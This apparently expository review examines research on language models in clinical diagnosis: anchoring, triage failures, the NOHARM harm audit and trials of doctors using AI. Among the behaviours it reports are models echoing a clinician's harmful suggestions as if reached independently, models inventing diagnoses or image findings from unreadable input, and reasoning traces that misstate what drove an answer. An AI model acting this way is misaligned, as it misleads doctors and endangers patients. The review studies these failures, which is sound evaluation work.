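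Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). This does not prove that asking for more would have raised a particular model's score, since a more capable model may both ask better questions and know more medicine. Giving the weaker models the results they failed to request would test whether the missing information lowered their scores. The request procedure may also have caused part of the shortfall. About 17% of requests were invalid, another 15% were for results not yet available in that round, and the program ended a case after too many wrong requests.

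Models can also order too many tests. In Microsoft's sequential test, o3 working alone spent far more on tests than the doctors did. Clinicians should not assume that a model that orders too few tests in one setting will also do so in another.

Braitsch and colleagues also report strong anchoring. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66%) were still not fully right by the third round. Of 307 that began fully right, 156 (51%) had become partly or wholly wrong. They say that errors persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct diagnoses, but in their figures 66% of errors and 49% of correct diagnoses persisted, a ratio of about 1.3.

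Much of the deterioration came from a stricter standard, which by the third round required the exact molecular subtype and risk group for a full mark. In one case, the models correctly diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, in the first round and acute myeloid leukemia in the third, but their score dropped to "partially correct" because they did not give the complete classification. This omission is a deficiency, since the subtype affects treatment, but it is not anchoring, because the models changed their diagnosis when the facts changed.

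The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. All 32 models did worst on the differential, averaging 43.6% compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis. This agrees with the Boston result without relying on its all-or-nothing rule, which makes it more likely that the weakness is real.

OncoRounds addresses the second sense of "reproduce", that a model seeks and uses evidence as an expert would. The models did not meet that standard, at least in this specialty. The paper likens their errors to those of novice clinicians, but it bases this on the psychologist's account of human bias, not on a comparison with trainees who worked through the same cases.

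### Altered cases

A researcher can also change one part of a case and keep the rest the same. In the script concordance test, which medical schools developed for trainees, each item gives a short case and a hypothesis, then adds one finding. The test-taker rates how far the finding raises or lowers the likelihood of the hypothesis, on a scale from −2 to +2. Experts often disagree on these ratings, so the credit for an answer depends on how many members of an expert panel chose it.

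For Bowen's patient with the painful knee, the hypothesis might be an infected joint and the new fact a temperature of 39°C. If six of ten panelists answered +2, three answered +1 and one answered 0, a model that answered +2 would get full credit because that was the most popular choice. An answer of +1 would earn half credit (three divided by six), 0 would earn a sixth, and a negative answer would earn nothing. The test measures whether a model agrees with experts about the direction and rough size of a revision, not whether the revision is correct. If the panel overestimated the probability of disease after a positive test, as the practitioners in the earlier probability experiment did, a model would earn credit for making the same error.

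Another alteration removes the correct answer from a multiple-choice question and puts "none of the others" in its place. The knee case can show how this works:

1. The original question describes the attack, and adds that fluid from the knee contains urate crystals and grows no bacteria. The options are gout, an infected joint, rheumatoid arthritis and Lyme disease, and the model correctly chooses gout.
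2. The researcher replaces the word "gout" with "none of the others" and changes nothing else.
3. A model that can say why each remaining diagnosis fits badly should now choose "none of the others".
4. A model that depended on finding the word "gout" next to a familiar description may fall back on the closest remaining match, such as an infected joint.

The fall in accuracy over many such pairs is an estimate of how far the model relies on recognizing the expected answer. But accuracy may fall simply because models have seen few questions in which "none of the others" was right, so a fair test also includes questions in which it is wrong. A clinician must also check that each altered question still has a sound answer. Without the joint fluid result, the altered question would not have one, because nobody could safely exclude infection.

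A third alteration adds a detail that should make no difference, for example that a colleague of the patient recently had an infected knee. If infection then moves up the list, the model has responded to the mention of the disease rather than to evidence about this patient. Braitsch and colleagues cite Schmidgall and colleagues, who found that prompts designed to induce cognitive biases reduced the diagnostic accuracy of medical language models, some model families more than others. They also cite Laban and colleagues, who gave models the same instructions either all at once or over several turns of conversation. The models did significantly worse over several turns and often failed to recover from an early wrong assumption. A doctor who gives a model a case piece by piece runs the same risk, although the experiment was not specific to medicine.

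In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the records of inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The records included scans and radiologists' written reports. In the first run, the team accidentally supplied the reports as pictures only 128 pixels square, too small for a person to read. They repeated the run with legible pictures and the same scans, which let them compare seven models with and without legible reports.

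Six of the seven models scored lower without the reports. On a composite scale from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 3.28 to 2.90 and OpenAI's o3 from 3.25 to 3.10, while Claude 4.1 Opus did not change. The lower scores are evidence that most of the models were using the reports, and suggest that they could not get the same information from the scans. In a few further trials, models given only the illegible reports sometimes made up a diagnosis. A doctor who uploads a poor photograph of a report may therefore get a confident answer with no warning that the model could not read it.

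All these changes test the second sense of "reproduce", because they show what the answer depends on without relying on the model's explanation.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Other researchers grade the explanation itself. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had physicians write 1,536 items in Chinese and break each expected answer into separate criteria. Each criterion that contains a medical claim links to a supporting passage in the medical literature, but the benchmark does not trace how a model produced its answer.

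The ten models correctly answered 311 to 318 of 319 guideline recall questions. They did much worse on real laboratory reports that came with little context and no stated problem, with overall scores of 0.182 to 0.447 out of 1. For each report, a model had to identify what was wrong, calculate any necessary index, find the rule that applied, apply it to the patient and recommend something. An item scored zero if the answer contained a safety-critical error.

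| Step | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying the clinical information | 0.770 |
| Calculation | 0.392 |
| Matching to evidence | 0.165 |
| Applying the evidence | 0.366 |
| Recommendation | 0.160 |

Scores for matching were low, but an answer earned credit only if it stated the rule and named a source. A model that used the right threshold without saying so got none. All ten models did better at applying evidence than at matching it, which suggests that they often used a rule correctly without saying where it came from. Longer answers also scored higher in the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested for this, so part of each score reflects how much a model writes. Still, the large gap between near-perfect recall and poor use of a patient's results counts against treating a high examination score as a sign of clinical reasoning.

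Braitsch and colleagues graded the reasoning traces of the 17 models that showed them in full, using an adapted form of R-IDEA, the ten-point scale on which o1-preview had nearly perfect marks. The average was 8.22, and 91% of the traces reached 6, a proposed threshold for high-quality reasoning. The results section reports a moderate positive correlation of 0.56 between models' trace scores and their overall accuracy, although the abstract says that the scores "decorrelated from accuracy". A high trace score still did not guarantee high accuracy. The open model GPT-OSS 120B, for example, scored 8.90 for its reasoning but only 56.4% for accuracy.

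A more worrying result is that graders found a cognitive bias or a faulty step in only 8.8% of the traces, yet across all 32 models, more than half of the diagnoses in the first and third rounds were not fully correct. The two figures cover different sets of models, and many of these diagnoses were merely incomplete, but the graders must have seen nothing wrong in the traces for a large share of them. A doctor who checks a trace will therefore often find no flaw, even when the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete.

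Even a flawless trace may not describe what determined the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it does, and they can test this by changing a cue and checking whether the answer and the stated reason change. For example, if a model diagnoses gout in the knee case and writes that the absence of fever makes infection less likely, a researcher can change the recorded temperature from 36.8°C to 39.2°C and run the case again.

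| | The stated reason changes | The stated reason stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The diagnosis changes** | The temperature mattered, and the model reported it | The temperature mattered, but the trace hides this |
| **The diagnosis stays the same** | The trace follows the record, but the temperature may not have affected the answer | The model probably overlooked the temperature |

The lower left cell is the hardest to interpret because gout may remain the best diagnosis despite the fever, so an unchanged answer can be correct. It helps to ask for a probability of infection as well as a diagnosis, since a model that used the temperature should at least raise that probability. The researcher also needs to run each version many times because models give different answers to identical questions.

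A stricter version of the test adds a cue that no doctor would accept as a reason. The researcher might show the model several solved cases in which the right answer is always listed first, then present a new case with a wrong answer listed first. If the model chooses that answer, and would not have chosen it without the cue, the position caused the choice. A trace that mentions only the swollen joint and the uric acid level is then unfaithful, even if its medical reasoning is sound. The accident with the radiology reports was close to such an experiment, but it lacked a check of whether the models still cited the reports after they became illegible.

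These tests can refute, but not confirm, the claim that a model reproduces a clinician's reasoning in the third sense, by going through the same inner process. A trace that passes them identifies some of the facts the answer depends on, but not how the model combined them. To find that out, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity, which outsiders usually cannot do with the leading commercial systems. Bassett and colleagues had no access to the weights (the numbers set during training) of the models they tested. Braitsch and colleagues had to exclude the GPT-5 and Gemini series when grading traces because those models show only a summary of their reasoning. A doctor who uses one of these models is therefore reading a summary of a trace that may itself be unfaithful.

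### Whether a good justification rules out pattern matching

Bassett and colleagues argue that their results settle part of this question. Each of the ten models had to give a diagnosis and explain its reasons. Panels of two specialists had worked through 300 of the cases and set the reference answers. A "jury" of three language models then scored every diagnosis and every justification from 1 to 5. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis", although they also say that a true answer to the question is beyond the scope of their paper.

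The inference fails if a model can reach a diagnosis by pattern matching and then write a good justification for it, and there is little reason to doubt that it can. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has acute hepatitis B. Any system that has learned to associate certain antibodies with that disease can list them after making the diagnosis, and the list will match what the specialists wrote. If the system matches the wrong pattern, its reasons will support the wrong disease and score badly. Pattern matching with a justification added later would therefore produce the same high correlation as genuine reasoning.

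The scoring method raises the correlation further. According to the methods section, the jury saw the reference diagnosis but neither the patient's record nor the specialists' reasoning. But a separate table defines the reasoning score as the match between the model's reasoning and the specialists'. If the methods section is right, the jury could judge the reasoning by little except whether it supported the reference diagnosis, which is close to scoring the diagnosis twice. If the table is right, a wrong diagnosis still prevents a good match. The jury's reasoning scores correlated more strongly with its own diagnosis scores (0.85) than with the physicians' scores for the same kind of reasoning (0.66), though the second comparison used far fewer answers.

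Errors in the reference answers would have the same effect. Physicians senior to the specialists reviewed 20 cases in which the models and the specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher on average than the specialist panels when both were scored against the senior physicians' diagnoses. These cases were not a random sample, but where a panel was wrong, a model with the right answer lost marks for both its diagnosis and its reasoning.

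The paper's second example, a stroke, shows that a justification may get full marks for reasoning even if it omits a crucial finding. A panel of physicians gave the model's justification 5 out of 5, although it states only that a CT scan "would help rule out haemorrhage" and never gives the result. The specialists' argument depends on the scan showing no bleeding, which leaves a blocked artery as the likely cause. The treatment of a stroke also depends on that result.

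The correlation does rule out a model that attaches the same generic paragraph to every diagnosis. The reasons fit the answers, which is useful to a doctor who wants to check them against the record. To test the stronger claim, researchers could give a model a case and a diagnosis it did not choose, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and ask it to justify that diagnosis. If justifications for the correct diagnoses it was given scored as well as the originals, the score would not be evidence of how the model had reached its own diagnosis. I expect them to score about as well.

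Physicians who have looked at the models' work tend to be more sceptical. In a commentary, Attia attributes the strong final diagnoses in the Boston study to pattern matching on complete information, and Succi told Medical Economics that models "still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can". Both are interpreting scores, and neither a poor differential nor a good justification shows what process produced it.

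Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, collected physicians' judgements more systematically by asking 37 physicians to rate and rank analyses of nine cases, some written by models and some by other physicians. The physicians thought more highly of models with higher scores on standard medical benchmarks, but each further gain in score made less difference to their opinion. They were judging finished text, so we cannot tell from their ratings whether a model worked by association.

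Pattern matching is part of expert practice, but Bowen's experienced trainee also checked the feature that did not fit. Testing a model on altered cases can show whether it does the same when a case departs from the pattern, but reading a justification written to support the diagnosis cannot.

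## Safety audits and the errors that remain

Most scores in the case comparisons treat all errors about equally, so a high average can hide a few answers that would seriously harm a patient. Suppose that, over a hundred cases, one model makes 24 mild errors, such as ordering a needless blood test, and another makes three severe ones. The second model makes one-eighth as many errors, but it does three times worse if a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, as it does in one recent audit.

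Errors also differ in how easily a doctor can spot them. A doctor can check a false statement against the patient's record, but an omission is harder to catch. To notice that a test is missing from a plan, the doctor must already know that it belongs there, and a doctor who asked the AI for a plan may not know.

### How the NOHARM audit grades harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built their audit around severity. The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient and the specialist answers based on the chart. The team selected 100 of 4,356 such consultations, ten in each of ten specialties. They changed incidental details to protect the patients and added information to cases that were too sparse to interpret. The resulting cases are closer to what a doctor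 would ask a model than published case conferences are.

The grading has three stages:

1. Eight language models proposed suitable and unsuitable actions for each case. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug.
2. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 1 means that carrying it out could, and ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the action is debatable. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.
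3. A language model reads the answer under test and matches its recommendations to the rated list.

In NOHARM, physicians decide in advance how harmful each action is, and the model only checks whether an action is present. This division of labour matters because models judge harm poorly on their own. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different models' absolute scores for the same answers agreed barely better than chance (a coefficient of 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the task NOHARM gives it, the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78 respectively, on a similar scale).

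In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was due in two weeks. The grader found no errors in GPT-5.5's response, which advised cancelling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Its plan was orderly and included careful monitoring, so a doctor who did not know the guidance on such reactions could easily accept it.

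### Severe errors and omissions

The December 2025 version of the audit tested 31 models. The worst model made at least one error that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. These rates describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly, since no patient was treated on it. In the 2026 revision, which covers 20 general models and four clinical tools, Wu and colleagues report a range from 2.9% to 24.6%.

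A policy of doing nothing, which was also scored, had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases in the revision, more than any model. The models compare less well when errors are counted instead of cases, because a single bad answer can contain several errors. In the 2025 version, the two worst models each made about 40 severe errors across the 100 cases, while doing nothing produced 29.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors in the 2025 version and over 80% in the revision. Part of this share comes from the method, since omissions also made up 63.9% of severe errors for a program that chose actions at random. The grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a model to cover. These points make the exact percentage less reliable, but omissions still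 made up a larger share of severe errors for the models than for the random program, and much of the better models' lead came from missing fewer important tests.

Doctors also omit things. In the 2025 version, ten internists answered 30 of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points above them on a severity-weighted safety score, and the weakest scored 19.2 points below them. For the revision, Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 raised their scores, but they left out many suitable actions it had suggested. Adding all of its recommendations to the doctors' own plans would have produced better plans than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 wrote, so the two had missed different things.

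The revision also reports that four clinical tools that search medical references before answering outscored the four best general models. This differs from the earlier finding by Vishwanath and colleagues that general models outperform tools made for clinicians. The ranking seems to depend on which products researchers choose and what they give points for.

### Models that repeat the clinician's view

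NOHARM gives the model a case and a question, but a doctor who wants a second opinion often adds what she already thinks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how this input affects the model's answers, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model answered from the case alone, then with an expert's differential and proposed next steps, and then with an adversarial version of that input, which lacked the correct diagnosis and contained steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The team instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, and ran every combination 20 times.

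They also used 92 real submissions from clinicians who had worked on six unpublished cases, but tested them only on GPT-4o, an old model. The table shows how often the model's answer shared at least three items with the clinician's, before and after the model received the clinician's view.

| | Model alone | With the clinician's view |
|---|---|---|
| Case records: diagnoses | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| Case records: next steps | 20.3% | 53.8% |
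| Real submissions: diagnoses | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Real submissions: next steps | 12.6% | 75.2% |

Echoing occurs when a model repeats a clinician's opinion as if it had reached it independently. This is unsurprising given how models generate text, since a diagnosis already in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer. Lopez and colleagues also blame training that rewards agreement with consumers. Echoing is harder to notice than flattery because the repeated diagnosis appears in a new list with its own justification, whereas a phrase like "you are right" makes it clear that the model is responding to the doctor.

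The expert's view raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, but the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model could improve just by copying it. The adversarial view lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

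Of the adversarial next steps, clinicians rated 246 as potentially harmful. The models repeated many of them.

| Potential harm of the step | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The middle column overstates what one doctor would see, because a doctor normally asks only once. It also includes steps the model might have proposed without the clinician's input. Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 39% of the steps in the "mild" category at least once, but the clinician's input raised that model family's average overlap with harmful steps by only about half a percentage point. The right-hand column is better evidence of a systematic problem, although only 27 steps appear to fall in the "death" category.

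When the three models tested were told that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning, they recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to the adversarial view and kept the benefit of the expert view. However, this did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

### What the model's agreement is worth

Lopez and colleagues then had the clinician argue for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible alternative if the model had chosen correctly. When a doctor and a model disagree and one of them is right, the model's switch to the doctor's diagnosis is evidence for that diagnosis only if the model switches more often when the doctor is right than when the doctor is wrong. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the model's agreement. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures.

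| Model | Yields when the doctor is right | Yields when the doctor is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

If a doctor thinks she has a 50% chance of being right, and GPT-4o changes its answer to match hers after she argues for it, that probability rises only to 51%. With GPT-5 on high reasoning, it rises to 81%. But GPT-5 also rejected about three-quarters of the correct arguments, so if it keeps its original answer, her probability falls only to 44%. These exact values apply to difficult published cases and short, polished arguments. A doctor can still expect the model's opinion to be most informative when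 she gets it before giving her own.

### Missed emergencies

Doctors should act on a cannot-miss diagnosis even when its probability is low. If missing a disease does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor should act once the probability of disease exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. An AI system can therefore estimate the risk well and still give dangerous advice if it doesn't lower its threshold for action to account for the harm of a miss.

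Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, looked for this failure inside four older open models. They gave the models data on 768 women, asked whether each was at high or low risk of diabetes, and varied the stated costs of the two kinds of error. The models' internal activity separated the women who developed diabetes from those who did not about as well as conventional statistical methods do, and it also encoded which error was stated to be worse. But the answers shifted consistently in the right directions as the costs changed in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. The models often reacted to the size of the stated cost regardless of which error it applied to. It is not known whether current models do the same in an emergency, but this pattern could help explain advice that names a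 danger and then underreacts to it.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In one case, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes had blood results showing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. In some runs, the service named the condition but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when the correct advice was to go to the emergency department.

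The study's headline finding is that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers about two scenarios, and 28 of the 33 concerned a single asthma attack, in which the service treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It correctly recommended going to hospital for all 128 versions of four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, so the under-triage rate across all six scenarios was 17%. The service also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of answers about patients who could have stayed at home.

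In the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, a reviewer suggested that the failures at both extremes reflect the mix of cases in the training data. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame the test, which required one of four letters as the answer and discouraged clarifying questions. In their version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the 25 letter-only runs and all 25 free-answer runs. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

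Their results only partly clear the models. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and with the original study's exact prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the emergency in only 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis versions. Forced choices are also common in medical software, so a hospital that asks a model to fill in a triage category could reproduce the failure, even if the same model would give good advice in a conversation.

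Triage is hard for people too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses assigned the same category as physicians for 53.1% of children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1%, and Grok 3 for 47.0%. Agreement with a physician is a weaker standard than the child's later outcome.

Whether a model omits advice can depend on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from missing advice on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in five of ten time-critical scenarios. It scored at least 0.8 in all nine scenarios on harm reduction, the practice of making a risky behaviour safer, and 4 in one of them. A model that does well on emergencies may therefore still leave out advice on other subjects.

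### Premature closure

A model can settle on a diagnosis too early because its first guess becomes part of the text from which it generates the rest. In the knee case, once the model has written "gout", it is more likely to explain the crystals than to ask about fever. We can't tell from the Mass General Brigham scores how often this happens, but the argument experiment gives more direct evidence of whether a model revises a wrong diagnosis. When GPT-5 on high reasoning had given a wrong diagnosis and was then shown a sound argument for the right one, it changed its answer only 26.3% of the time.

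### Invented findings, wrong doses and misread images

Because a model outputs likely text, it can produce a plausible test result or reference that does not exist. In the knee case, it might cite a raised uric acid level that nobody measured, because descriptions of gout often include one. Wu and colleagues did not score citations, so a good result in their audit does not show that a tool's references are real or support its claims.

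Their audit also measures dosing errors coarsely. It gives half credit to an answer with the right drug but the wrong dose or duration, although for some drugs that difference decides whether the treatment is safe. Medical text most often gives the usual dose, which may be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. Guidance also changes after a model's training ends, and older advice may be more common than newer advice. For example, older texts recommend higher doses of colchicine for acute gout than doctors now use. A tool that searches current references can avoid this error if it finds the right document and applies it correctly.

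A high score on imaging questions may not show that a model used the images. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models did well on such questions with the images removed, presumably by using clues in the text. The models also sometimes confidently described images that nobody had supplied. A doctor who forgets to attach a knee X-ray could therefore receive a report of no fracture. The Johannesburg models made a similar error when they made up diagnoses from illegible reports.

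### Unstable answers and misplaced confidence

An AI system's advice should not get worse when a case changes in a way that makes no clinical difference. Wu and colleagues wrote ten versions of each case with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. They then tracked each system's worst score as they added versions. Adding versions can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged, but the score fell further for the general models than for the clinical tools.

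*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* included a scenario in which a patient had thoughts of suicide and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added laboratory values and vital signs.

The way a clinician states a wrong diagnosis also affects whether a model abandons the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned it 73.9% of the time when the clinician gave no reasons, compared with 42.9% when the clinician gave reasons. GPT-5 without reasoning showed the opposite pattern, at 16.5% and 45.7%. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but they did not test this explanation.

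A model's stated confidence may not warn doctors of an error. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the diagnoses to which it assigns an 80% probability prove correct. A single estimate can be far off, as o1-preview's was for a urinary infection. A model can also be good at ranking patients by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Llama 3.1 8B carried useful information about who would develop diabetes, but in Liu and colleagues' test without stated costs, it labelled as high risk 88% of the women who did and 51% of those who did not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also warn that the percentage a model writes depends on the wording of the prompt and is not a report of its internal state.

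Running the same case several times is a partial alternative. Lopez and colleagues found that keeping only the steps that appeared in most runs removed many harmful ones, but also about a fifth of the helpful ones. A model can also be consistently wrong. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 symptom-only versions of the asthma case, so the majority answer would have been wrong too.

### Unequal performance across patients

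A model may serve some patients worse because they appear less often in its training data, or because the medical literature contains false beliefs about them. Lopez and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeated race-based misconceptions and recommended different care according to patients' social background.

Ramaswamy and colleagues varied race and gender in otherwise identical cases and found no significant effect. The under-triage rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the true effect could be anything from a halving of the odds of under-triage to a sevenfold increase. That range is too wide to support Ranji's conclusion, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, that the service lacked the biases seen in other studies.

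A patient's age may also affect how well models perform. *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (Xi, 2026) reports that the 21 models in the Mass General Brigham study did worse on young adults. The study used only 29 vignettes, so the difference could reflect the diseases those patients happened to have rather than their age. Changing only the patient's age in a vignette would separate the two explanations.

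Vignettes also hide differences in how well people describe their symptoms. Ranji discusses an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which models gave accurate advice on complete scenarios, but accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public supplied the information. Participants left out details or misread the replies, and the models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term. A patient who struggles to explain a problem may therefore get worse advice from a model that treats everyone's words alike.

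### Older and newer models

Severe errors appear to have become rarer in the best systems. The lowest rate in Wu and colleagues' audit fell from about 9% of cases in the 2025 version to 2.9% in the revision. The two versions are not directly comparable, but the severe error rate for doing nothing rose from 29% to 37%, so more lenient marking alone does not explain the drop. The highest rate hardly changed, so choosing a model is a safety decision.

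Newer reasoning models also resist a misleading colleague better. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, the misleading view lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 10.4 percentage points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points on its higher reasoning settings. For Qwen3, reasoning cut the loss from 11.7 points to 3.9. More reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with more reasoning GPT-5 was also reluctant to accept correct arguments.

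Models released in 2026 still under-triage some cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, with 50 answers per model on high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of these answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Even ChatGPT-5.5 failed to recognise all the warning signs in 12%.

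## Randomised trials of doctors working with AI

A model that outscores doctors on written cases helps patients only if the doctors who consult it make better decisions. Researchers test this by randomly choosing which doctors may use a model and comparing their answers with the other doctors' answers. The best-known early trial found almost no benefit, and much of the later work is a response to it.

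### The 2023 trial and its unexplained gap

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023, about half of them still in training. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six of the unpublished landmark cases.

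Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%. That score was based on only 18 answers (three per case), and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the unassisted doctors was 2 to 30 points. Doctors who copied those answers would still have scored far better than the doctors who used GPT-4 however they chose.

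The scores measure written reasoning and the choice of next steps as well as diagnostic accuracy. Doctors named three possible diagnoses and could earn 5 points for each: 1 if it was plausible, 2 for the findings that supported it and 2 for the findings against it. The final diagnosis and the next steps were worth 2 points each, for a total of 19. A doctor who chose the wrong final diagnosis but earned every other point would score 89%, while one who lost points only for leaving out the findings against each candidate would score 13 out of 19, or 68%. This scoring favours a model that fills in every box over a doctor who spends about nine minutes on a case. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, but the confidence interval (0.9 to 4.0) included 1, meaning no effect.

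Goh and colleagues suggested that the gap between GPT-4 alone and doctors with GPT-4 came from prompting. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas the doctors received no training. The trial did not test this explanation. All 22 doctors whose chat transcripts survived had used GPT-4, so the doctors did not ignore it. The estimated gain was 5 points for doctors who already used ChatGPT more than once a month and zero for the others, but the interval for the regular users (−7 to 16) is too wide to show that practice helps.

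Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, describe a later analysis of the doctors' chat logs. Some doctors pasted in the entire case, while others copied parts of it, wrote their own summary or typed short searches. No approach was associated with higher scores. The doctors chose their own approach, so the comparison was not an experiment, but it counts against the idea that pasting in the whole case would have closed the gap. Doctors may also have rejected good advice because they were overconfident, though Barone and colleagues point out that the trial did not establish this either.

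Sánchez counts this as the only randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but there are now several more.

### Management decisions

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a second trial from the same three institutions, with 92 physicians and five vignettes about what to do for the patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with conventional resources alone (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about 119 seconds longer per case. Barone and colleagues note that the extra time could reflect useful thought or the burden of checking GPT-4's output.

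The gap almost disappeared in the comparison by Brodeur and colleagues, which used these vignettes. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as doctors with GPT-4. The marking scheme's emphasis on thoroughness may explain part of this, because a doctor could gain points by adding sensible items from the model's long answer to her own, without having to choose between the two.

### A structured exchange between doctor and model

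*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested whether a better-designed exchange with GPT-4 would help doctors diagnose. The team reused the six vignettes and the 19-point scheme from the 2023 trial. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 rather than retraining it, and a facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, so the doctors no longer had to invent a prompt.

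The 70 doctors followed one of two workflows:

- **AI first.** The doctor pasted in the case and read the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing an answer.
- **AI second.** The doctor answered first, using conventional resources, and then pasted in the case together with that answer. After reading the model's analysis, the doctor either revised the answer or kept it.

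The model also produced a synthesis of the two opinions, a table showing whether the doctor, the model or both had proposed each diagnosis, with brief comments on the evidence for and against it. For the man with the painful knee, the table might list gout as proposed by both and an infected joint as proposed by the model alone, with a comment that nobody had yet tested the joint fluid. The doctor could then question the model about any of this. The synthesis was a standard part of the AI-second workflow and optional in the other workflow.

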